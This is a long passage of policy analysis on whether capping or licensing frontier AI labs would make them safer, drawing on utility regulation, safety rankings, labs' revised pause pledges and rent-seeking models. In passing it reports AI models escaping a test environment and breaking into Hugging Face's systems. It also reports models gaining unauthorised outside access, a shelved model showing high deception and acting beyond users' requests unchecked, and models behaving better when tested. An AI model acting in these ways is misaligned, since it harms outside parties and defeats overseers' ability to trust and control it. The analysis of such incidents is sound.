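If a government also regulated the labs' prices by their rate of return, it would first have to decide which costs to approve. A gas regulator can compare the cost of replacing a mile of pipe across many projects. A frontier lab's biggest investments are in computing power, and it can use the same chips for safety research and for training a more capable model.

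The Averch–Johnson effect could then lead labs to favor chips over safety researchers. Suppose a regulator lets a lab earn two percentage points more than its cost of capital on $10 billion of chips that the lab says it needs for safety research. The lab makes an extra $200 million in the first year, and it also has the chips. It would earn nothing extra by spending $200 million on safety researchers. The regulator would have to check what the lab ran on those chips, which is much harder than checking that a pipeline exists.

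A price cap would avoid this problem, but the lab would keep any money it saved by testing less. To tell an efficiency gain from a cut in safety, the regulator would need a reliable measure of safety. Nuclear regulators had counts of shutdowns, fires and radiation doses that meant roughly the same thing at every plant, yet researchers still disagreed about whether safety had improved. AI labs have no such agreed measure. They report incidents, but a lab that looks harder for dangerous behaviour will probably find more of it, and so may look worse than a careless rival.

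Auditing a lab's paperwork would be a poor substitute for testing its defences. The lab could meet every requirement in a detailed policy for protecting its models and still have a serious security hole. That hole might go unnoticed for years, as the bad weld in PG&E's San Bruno gas pipeline did for 54 years.

The cost of small faults is the hardest part of the nuclear example to reproduce in AI. When a reactor malfunctions, it often has to stop, and the owner immediately loses money. An AI model that gives a user dangerous advice usually keeps running and earning. Labs lose revenue when their services crash, so they have good reason to make them reliable, but a reliable service can still give dangerous advice.

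The closest AI parallel to a reactor shutdown came in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to switch off two of its models. Anthropic lost sales because of a reported weakness in the models' safeguards, before any catastrophe. But the order was improvised, and other labs could not learn from it which faults would lead to a shutdown or how to avoid one. A regular system of temporary suspensions might give labs a stronger reason to prevent small faults, but it would also give them a reason to hide those faults. A lab can hide a fault more easily than a reactor's owner can hide that the reactor has stopped supplying electricity.

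## How AI labs' safety effort has varied with their market position

California's regulators could work out what PG&E earned and roughly what it spent on its pipelines because they could make the company disclose its accounts. Nobody outside the AI labs can do the same for their safety work. But since 2023 the labs have grown richer, overtaken one another and rewritten their safety policies, and these changes provide some direct evidence on whether a lab in a stronger position takes more care. None of the labs has held one of a limited number of licences that it could lose, so the evidence tells us more about the effects of money and rivalry than about the effect of charter value.

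### What outsiders can measure

A lab's market position could mean its revenue, the rank of its best model, or how easily it can raise money. Labs can rank differently on these measures. Meta earns far more than Anthropic, mostly from advertising, but Anthropic has the stronger models. A cap on licences would mainly raise profits from frontier models, so those profits would be the best measure, but Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba don't report them separately.

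Safety effort is even harder to measure. Alphabet and Meta publish their total spending on research and development but not how much of it goes to safety, which American accounting rules don't require them to disclose. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock-market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Once listed, they would have to publish their revenue and losses, but the same accounting rules would let them leave out their safety budgets.

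OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives one of the few figures from any lab for computing power. The company had started to monitor its most capable models whenever they used tools during training or testing. It estimated that the monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of the "inference compute" being monitored, meaning the computing power that runs the models. If the monitored work took up 30% of OpenAI's chips, for example, the monitoring would need another 6%. OpenAI did not say what share of its chips the monitored work used, so outsiders can't convert its estimate into a share of the company's total computing power.

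Outsiders can also look at safety staff, published papers, testing time and postponed releases. Staff counts depend on where a lab draws the line between safety and product work, and some work, such as training on human feedback, was both. Paper counts give minor and major results equal weight, and a lab that fears its rivals may keep its most useful findings secret. Testing time is hard to compare because a lab can run a hundred tests in a week or one test for a month. A postponed release at least shows that a lab made a real sacrifice, but the public learns of it only if someone discloses it.

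Even with perfect figures, a lab's safety spending can rise while its share of the research budget falls. Suppose a lab spends $300 million of a $3 billion research budget on safety, then wins more of the market and spends $600 million of a $9 billion budget. Its safety spending has doubled, but safety's share of the budget has fallen from 10% to 6.7%. Whether the world is safer depends on what the lab did with the other $5.7 billion it added to the budget. If most of it went into making models more capable, the extra safety work may not have kept up with the new capabilities.

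### Nine labs on one scorecard

The broadest comparison of labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before June 3, 2026. A score of 4 is an A and a score of 0 is an F. The existential safety column covers what a lab does to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe for all of humanity.

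| Lab | Overall grade (score) | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
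| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | No |

The three labs with the best grades also make the most capable models. If grades were unrelated to capability, the same three labs would top both lists only one time in 84, so the link is probably real. It may exist because leading labs have the money and time to be careful, or because their care came first and attracted customers. Labs at the frontier also have more to be careful about. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and a weaker model would not have needed that restriction.

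Revenue fits the grades less closely. Statisticians compare two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n labs, where d is the difference between a lab's places in the two rankings, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)].

By the usual 5% standard, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant in a comparison of seven labs, or 0.70 in a comparison of nine.

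Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba had the highest total company revenue in 2025, followed by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral are far behind and are simplest to treat as tied. This rough order has a correlation of about 0.6 with the Index. If SpaceX's revenue counts as xAI's, because SpaceX now owns it, the correlation drops by a third, to about 0.4. Both figures are below 0.70.

That doesn't prove revenue is irrelevant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a comparison of nine labs would fail to detect it about three times in four. A capped industry would be even harder to study. If it had only three labs, chance alone would produce identical or exactly opposite rankings one time in three, so no result could be statistically significant.

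The Index may also measure openness as much as safety. The five labs that answered the institute's survey took the top five places, although fifth-placed Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, and a lab that explains what it does gives reviewers more to credit. None of the 37 indicators measures how much a lab spends on safety.

Government regulation also affects labs' safety efforts, but not consistently. The reviewers thought the three Chinese labs' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. Mistral, the leading AI company in the heavily regulated European Union, ranked last.

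Meta and xAI are the best evidence that money alone doesn't make a lab careful. Meta could pay for the largest safety programme in the industry out of its advertising profits, and it got a D+. xAI joined SpaceX in February 2026, yet its grade fell from D to F between the winter and summer editions. The reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Leaders' beliefs seem to explain more here than their labs' budgets. Anthropic's founders set up the company because they were concerned about safety, while the reviewers said that Mistral's leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI.

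Each of the nine labs got its lowest or joint-lowest grade for existential safety. Anthropic, for example, earned a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety. These grades fit the expectation that labs will underinvest in safety work whose benefits are mostly shared. But they could also reflect the difficulty of the problem, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee the safety of AI far more capable than people.

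### The 20% that OpenAI promised

Following one lab over time removes some of these problems, because a lab's home country and disclosure habits usually vary less over time than they do between labs.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team for "superalignment", its name for the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, and put two of its best-known researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in charge. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never given it the promised share.

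OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power the company had in July 2023 and none of what it acquired later. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 1.25% of it by July 2027.

OpenAI had an unusually strong lead when it made this promise. GPT-4 was four months old, and no competitor had a model as good. By the time the team broke up, Google and Anthropic had nearly caught up, so growing competition could explain why the chips went elsewhere. But ChatGPT's customers were also using all the computing power OpenAI could find, and a lab without rivals would have had the same reason to use the chips to serve them. Relations inside the company had also broken down. In November 2023 Sutskever joined the other directors in dismissing Altman, who returned within days, and this can't have helped the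 team in arguments over chips.

The episode counts against the idea that a lab with a comfortable lead will invest in safety. OpenAI had the lead and Microsoft's money, and it had publicly promised the team chips, but the team still didn't get them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some labs' written policies now say openly that their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarises the company's rules for dealing with models that could cause severe harm. It includes a clause for the case in which another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, as long as it first does four things:

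1. It confirms that the risks have actually changed.
2. It announces publicly that it is making an adjustment.
3. It concludes that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The test of overall risk becomes easier to pass as the rival behaves worse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from the rival's model, removing a safeguard from OpenAI's model may add little to the total danger. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it passes the test. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety leaders makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

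A clause like this makes a lab's safety depend on how many competitors it has. If each rival has a 10% chance in a given year of releasing something that triggers the clause, the chance that at least one does is 34% with four rivals and 19% with two. A cap that cut the industry from five labs to three would therefore help. But the clause covers any frontier developer, including foreign ones. If two foreign labs are also close enough to count, the same cap lowers the chance only from 47% to 34%.

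The clause could also discourage rivals from cutting corners on safety, since they would know that OpenAI might soon follow and cancel their advantage. This deterrent would work best among a few labs that can see what the others are doing.

In February 2026, Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy and withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic argues in the new version that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

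This is the most direct evidence of rivalry weakening a safety policy, because the lab gives rivalry as its reason. The lab's argument against pausing holds only if it is more careful than the labs that would overtake it, and every lab can believe that about itself. The argument is also convenient for a company that would lose money by pausing.

Convenience is probably only part of the explanation in Anthropic's case. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June 2026 it called for a global pause in AI development. A company that cared only about revenue would be unlikely to do either. Anthropic's leaders seem to think that restraint is worthwhile if everyone practises it but dangerous if only Anthropic does, which is how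 a racing lab would reason in the models discussed earlier.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

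Another explanation would apply even to a lab with no rivals. A promise to pause doesn't restrict a lab while its models are far from the level considered dangerous. Labs made these promises when that level was distant and began to withdraw them as they approached it. Competition makes such a promise harder to keep, but a monopolist with a very profitable model ready for release would also be tempted to reconsider. These four labs also had the four highest grades in the Index, which could mean that strong labs retreat first, or only that labs with no pledges have none to withdraw.

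### One lab paused and its closest rival did not

OpenAI did pause that summer. In July its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a different model it was about to finish. OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards for a critical model during development as well as before release, so the company slowed its work on Astra.

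On August 18 OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to sell. In this kind of training, a model improves through trial and error. The company's largest planned run of it was still on hold. Many other projects were waiting to move to more secure computers, and OpenAI had given safety research priority. The company wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety.

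Four days before that announcement, Anthropic had argued the opposite, saying that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had just published. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone mistakenly gave them internet access, though they had not escaped from their test environment.

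The two labs faced much the same market that month. They sold competing models to the same kinds of customers, expected to list their shares, and were going through the government's voluntary review. Competition, the coming listings and government pressure could each have affected both labs, but they can't easily explain why only one paused. The listings could have encouraged or discouraged a pause, because pausing might slow the growth that investors wanted to see, but another break-in just before a share sale could be worse.

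The remaining differences are in the labs' rules and recent experience. OpenAI's framework still required it to slow down when a model might be critical, while Anthropic had withdrawn its comparable commitment six months earlier. OpenAI had also just had the more embarrassing accident, in which its models broke into someone else's computers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) paraphrases the company as telling reporters that the new measures were "not simply a reaction" to the break-in. Both the rule and the accident may have contributed, since a company can enforce a written rule more easily in the month after such an accident.

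OpenAI's researchers may also have influenced its decision to pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Competition can favour safety in this way because a researcher who objects to a lab's conduct can threaten to join a rival. If a cap reduced the number of frontier labs from five to three, a dissatisfied researcher would have two alternatives instead of four, and labs might worry less about losing her.

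A shortage of chips may have made it cheaper for OpenAI to slow down. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A lab that delays a training run during a shortage can use some of the chips to serve paying customers. This is only a possibility, because OpenAI has not given it as a reason for the August pause and the shortage became public only afterwards.

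OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing that it would slow development. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model was the company's most capable broadly available one and its first to reach the critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI had strengthened its protections against harmful use accordingly. Four weeks is a substantial delay in an industry where a lead can disappear in months. But the slowdown ended with OpenAI selling a model that had reached the critical level, and the company was already rewriting the framework that had required the slowdown.

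Based on earlier models of racing labs, a cautious move by one lab might slow the others, especially when there are few labs. Anthropic's reaction gives little evidence of such an effect, at least over a few weeks. But OpenAI's pause was short, and a rival has less reason to respond to a delay it expects to end soon.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI then went further than a short delay. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

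Customers would notice those faults. A business that asks an AI agent to tidy its files doesn't want the agent to delete half of them and then hide the deletion. Shelving the model therefore protected OpenAI's sales as well as the public, and a lab that cared only about profit might have done the same. The decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a hidden danger in a popular model.

OpenAI's market position also made the decision easier. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days, so customers who wanted a strong model could still buy one from OpenAI. The company went without an improved version for some weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A lab whose current model had fallen behind would have found it much harder to shelve the replacement. This fits the idea that a lab with a secure business is more willing to wait, but OpenAI had that security without any protection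 from new competitors.

None of the other pressures on OpenAI that autumn explains its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 especially well. Families had brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, but those cases concern a different kind of failure. In June the government had approved access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*), but OpenAI gave its own test results, not a government request, as the reason for shelving GPT-6.1. The expected share listing could again have been a reason either to release the model or to hold it back.

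The beliefs of OpenAI's leaders may have mattered more. Three weeks earlier its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for the whole industry to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that on the same day the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. OpenAI's researchers could see how fast their models were improving, and some were evidently alarmed. But many of the company's leaders had also worked there in 2023 and 2024, when the superalignment team was short of chips. If beliefs were the cause, either they had changed or the danger had become harder to ignore.

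On the day it confirmed the decision, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes protections at each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, tests of whether the model behaves as intended before wide internal use, and safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour after release. OpenAI also wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The events of August and September make this believable, but the claim is the company's own, and outsiders can't tell how much sooner the models would have appeared under the old rules.

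The Wall Street Journal had reported the shelving before OpenAI confirmed it. Labs may well have abandoned other models that the public never heard about, since a lab that cancels a model before planning a launch has nothing to announce. Counting delays and cancellations therefore favours labs that find problems close to release, or whose employees talk to journalists.

### Why the labs ask for common rules

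Altman and Greg Brockman say OpenAI's pause in training and testing weakened its competitive position, and they argue that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They made this argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, which calls competition a source of progress and choice but also proposes limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities.

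These statements fit the theory of racing, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to make them. Once a lab has paid for stricter safeguards, it gains if the law makes its rivals pay for them too. In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company had not previously backed some of the bills and had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities. The timing fits that explanation, but OpenAI had also just spent the summer paying for new safeguards and may have wanted its rivals to have to do the same.

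Lehane's proposal would not obviously protect OpenAI from newcomers. He wants the requirements to apply to the handful of well-resourced labs with the most capable systems, with start-ups and small developers exempt, and he warns against a federal framework that would entrench incumbents. A company hoping for profits protected from competition would be unlikely to put those positions in writing, though any start-up that reached the frontier would still have to bear the cost of the requirements.

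The labs have been much vaguer about when they would stop. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all supported the option of a pause, but only if well-funded labs in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms. None offered to stop first or defined what would start or end a pause. OpenAI's proposal in November still had no figure for its first threshold or description of the evidence a lab would need to pass it.

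Those conditions show which competitors the labs worry about. An American cap on licences could remove a fourth or fifth domestic lab, but it would not satisfy a lab that refuses to stop until its Chinese rivals do. The labs have also proposed limits shared with their existing competitors, rather than fewer competitors.

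## Which licence terms decide the effect on safety

Two governments could each license three labs and have opposite effects on safety, because a cap fixes the number of labs but not how they win their licences, how long they keep them or what they must do in return.

| Licence term | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|
| Number of licences | Each lab's profits, what it has to lose and how many rivals it races |
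| Method of award | What labs compete on before the licences exist |
| Length and renewal | Charter value, especially near the end of a term |
| Grounds for revocation | Whether careful work or political favour keeps a licence safe |
| Floor on safety spending | The amount of safety research |
| Limit on speed | The race itself |
| Control of profits | Money for safety, and the gap between winning and coming second |
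| Duty to share safety findings | How far one lab's research protects the others |

American officials currently see having more labs as good. Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, would not tell Broadband Breakfast whether four or five was enough. Both were talking about competition, not safety, but a cap on the number of labs would have to overcome that view.

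### The race to win a licence

Suppose Congress announces that only the three labs with the best models in 18 months will get licences. Finishing second or third would be nearly as good as finishing first, but the fourth lab would lose its frontier business. Labs near the cut-off would have more reason to rush than they do now, and the licence's safety conditions would not yet apply.

Economists call spending to win a profit that the state hands out "rent-seeking". In the standard model, which Gordon Tullock developed, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. Take five firms competing for one licence worth $50 billion. If a firm spends x billion and the other four spend X billion in total, its expected profit in billions is

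50x/(x + X) − x.

Each firm keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. This happens when 50X/(x + X)² = 1, where x is the firm's own spending and X is its rivals' combined spending, both in billions of dollars. The five firms are identical, so X = 4x and each spends $8 billion. Together they spend $40 billion, or 80% of the $50 billion rent. If they competed in the same way for three such licences, with the state drawing the winners one at a time, each would spend about $16 billion. Their total spending would almost double to $78 billion, but fall to 52% of the three licences' combined rent.

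The winner of a single licence still has $50 billion to lose, so competing for the licence doesn't reduce charter value. But it uses up money that labs might have spent on safety work.

How labs spend the $40 billion depends on how the state chooses the winner. If it picks the lab with the best model, they spend the money on chips and training runs. If officials have wide discretion, much of it goes into lobbying. If the state picks the lab with the best safety record, labs spend the money on safety, and the contest does some good. But labs would concentrate on whatever the regulator scored, and counting reported failures would penalise the labs that looked hardest for them.

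An auction would avoid most of the waste, because the winning bid would go to the public. But the highest bidder may be the lab that most underestimates the dangers or plans to spend the least on safety, so the government would need to set the safety conditions before anyone bid. Alternatively, it could give licences to the labs that had qualified by some past date, so that no lab could speed up to qualify. That only works if the labs don't anticipate it, and it gives the whole rent to incumbents for free.

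### Keeping a licence

A longer licence gives a lab more to lose, but the chance of renewal can matter more than length. Suppose the licence in the earlier example, which earns $7 billion a year, lasts five years. At a discount rate of 10%, it is worth only about $6 billion at the start of its final year if the lab can't renew it. It is worth about $24 billion at that point if the lab has a 50% chance of renewal each time, and about $56 billion if the chance is 90%.

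Renewal also makes it easier to remove a careless lab, because the lab has to show that it deserves another term. The regulator would still hesitate to lose one of three suppliers. It could make the threat of non-renewal more believable by keeping a fourth lab qualified to step in, although that lab would need another source of revenue in the meantime. Congress could also extend the licences of labs that complete safety studies, as it extended market exclusivity for drug makers that ran trials in children.

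Drug companies have a similar reason to stay on good terms with their regulator, even when nobody threatens to close them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that a drug company's profits depend heavily on drugs not yet approved, and that a good reputation with the regulator can make approval faster and more likely. Frontier labs replace their models far more often than drug companies replace their drugs, so a government that approved each model would have strong influence over the labs without capping their number.

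The grounds for refusing or revoking a licence determine what labs do to get and keep one. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* compulsory outside testing of models above a computing-power threshold. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release because of four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

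With a narrow list like this, a lab knows what work will protect its business. American practice in 2026 has been much looser. Axios described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies with few published standards. If officials could revoke a $70 billion licence on that basis, a sensible lab would spend heavily on its relations with them.

### A safety floor or a speed limit

The simplest way to make protected labs spend more on safety is to require it. Gan tests this in the model of three racing labs by forcing each to put a larger share of its computing power into safety research. The labs can still divide the rest between serving customers and capability research. The table compares this requirement with limits on capability research that leave safety research at its original 5%.

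| Rule for all three labs | Capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| At least 10% for safety | 59% | 67.5% |
| At least 25% for safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| At most 10% for capability research | 10% | 52% |
| At most 5% for capability research | 5% | 40% |
| Best common speed for the labs | 0.06% | 5.8% |

Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Raising that share fivefold, from 5% to 25%, therefore speeds up learning by only about 62%. By the model's formulas, this would cut the probability of catastrophe to about 46% if the labs kept their original speed. But in the model the labs put all their remaining computing power into capability research, so the probability falls only to 53.6%.

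If the labs must also move at the best common speed, the two rules together lower the probability to 4.1%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the speed limit, which lowers the probability to 5.8% without the 25% safety share.

The 25% floor and the 10% limit on capability research give almost the same probability of catastrophe but affect customers very differently. Under the floor, the labs finish the takeoff period in about 16 months and have no computing power left for customers. Under the limit, they take about 28 months and can use 85% of their computing power to serve customers, who get more of today's AI but wait longer for better models.

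The model probably understates the benefit of the floor, because it doesn't count revenue from customers during the takeoff period. Its labs therefore give up that revenue, but no real lab could stop serving customers. A lab that needed the money would have less room to speed up. A floor above 50% would also limit a lab's speed, because it would leave less than half of the computing power for capability research.

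The results also depend on the model's assumption that safety learning is determined by safety's share of computing power, not the total amount. Under this assumption, a lab that doubles its chips without changing that share learns nothing extra about safety. As before, a speed limit would achieve less if the danger were lower.

Both rules would be hard to enforce, because a lab can use the same chips for safety or capability research. A lab has a reason to call capability research "safety" under either a floor or a speed limit, but it has more to gain under a speed limit, because secretly speeding up while its rivals obey improves its chance of winning the prize. A cap might help most with enforcement. Inspectors would have fewer labs to watch, and each lab would have a valuable licence to lose if they caught it cheating.

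### What the Accord's audits can do

The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026 resembles a safety floor more than a speed limit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the labs develop their models.

Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. Even if the audits raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe in the model would still be 53.6%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would go faster, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

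This is convincing as a point about incentives, but the model includes no auditors. A real auditor might find that an AI model deceives its users, and the board might then postpone the release, as OpenAI postponed and then abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Audits can therefore affect speed. Under the Accord, however, the company that would lose money by waiting still makes the decision. Requiring the same audits by law would change little unless a bad result could block a release.

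### Sharing profits and findings

A government could also try to reduce the labs' incentive to race. Taxing all the labs' profits at the same rate would not do this, because it would leave the ratio of the prize to the base stake unchanged.

Making the winner share its gains would work better. In Gan's main example, the prize is half of everything the three labs stand to earn. If the licence made the winner put half of the prize into a pool divided equally among the three, the prize would fall to a quarter of the total. In Gan's sensitivity test of that ratio, capability research falls to 8.4% of computing power and the probability of catastrophe to 48.7%. That is a larger reduction than the 25% safety floor achieves, and sharing the prize does not change the labs' total profits.

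The obvious objection to profit sharing is that a lab guaranteed a share of its rivals' profits has less reason to do anything well, including serve its customers. It would also be hard to separate the reward for being early from the reward for building a better product. If labs made such an arrangement privately, competition lawyers would call it a cartel.

A duty to share safety findings would cause fewer of these problems. In a three-lab race, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 59% if the duty made safety knowledge grow 50% faster, and to 44% if it doubled the growth rate, even after the labs sped up in response. The real gain would depend on how much the labs' research overlaps and how much they already publish.

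But a lab that must give away its findings has less reason to pay for the research, so a duty to share would work better alongside a required minimum of safety research. The regulator would also have to handle results that help labs build stronger models as well as safer ones.

### What the regulator can see

Most of these terms require someone to judge whether a model is safe. Carpenter and Ezell examined whether a government could do this the way it approves drugs, with compulsory tests and the power to refuse approval. They found that this approach fits AI poorly in several ways.

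Unlike a drug, an AI model can change after approval, when a customer trains it further or connects it to new tools, and it isn't clear when the result counts as a new model that needs its own approval. Drug regulators also know where to look for most side effects. They have measured liver damage for decades and can estimate how often a drug causes it. Tests of AI models mostly look for harms that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with bank stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

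An unreleased AI model can also be dangerous, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf. Someone might steal it, and in the summer of 2026 models from several labs broke into outside systems during tests. A regulator that checks models only just before release would act too late to prevent incidents like these. This is a good reason to license the company and its training as well as approve its products.

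Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that this kind of regulation may depend partly on an oligopoly, because an agency can keep track of only so many firms, though they say there is no proof of this. Banking gives some idea of the work involved, since American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

The argument supports having few labs, but not necessarily a legal cap. The cost of training may keep the number low without one, and frontier training takes large data centres that a government can find. If cheaper methods let small groups build dangerous models, a cap would not help the regulator find those groups.

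### Who writes the conditions

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that established firms use it to keep out newcomers. A few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. In the invented example of a cap at three labs, each lab gains $7 billion a year, for a total of $21 billion, or $42 for each of 500 million customers. A lab would pay a large staff of lobbyists to protect $7 billion, but few customers would write a letter over $42.

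Regulatory capture could affect AI safety in two ways. Licensed labs could persuade the regulator to set conditions that newcomers can't afford to meet, or to be lenient with labs that already have licences. Leniency is worse for safety, and a cap on licences makes it more likely because it creates the profits that labs would lobby to protect.

Critics already accuse the labs of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares such rules to an approval process that brand-name drug companies design to be too expensive for generic drugs. It quotes the technologist Arnaud Bertrand, who summarises Amodei's position as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition."

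Amodei's proposal doesn't limit the number of labs, and its tests would apply to Anthropic's own models. President Trump has made nearly the opposite complaint, asking why AI leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them. Support for slowing down also isn't limited to chief executives. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a July statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Many of them probably own shares in their employers, so their support doesn't rule out self-interest, but it makes it less plausible that the aim is purely to hurt competitors.

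The better test is what the rules would cost a newcomer. If an outside evaluation costs $200 million, that is 2% of revenue for a lab that earns $10 billion a year and 40% for one that earns $500 million. The government could remove most of that barrier by paying for evaluations or by charging fees in proportion to revenue.

The critics have a stronger case on downloadable models. A lab that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it after release, but a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A rule that releases must be reversible would therefore shut open developers out of the frontier. The danger might justify such a rule, but the rule would still benefit their closed competitors.

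### When safety cooperation looks like collusion

Three labs could try agreeing to slow down without waiting for a law, but American antitrust law limits agreements among competitors. Six days after Amodei's September call for a slowdown, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, along with OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, whose leaders had publicly agreed with him. The subscribers argue that the exchange amounted to an illegal agreement, because slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

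A safety motive may not be much of a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Senators had already tried to add a limited exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). However, Senator Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, and the Trump administration called the labs' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the idea a ruse.

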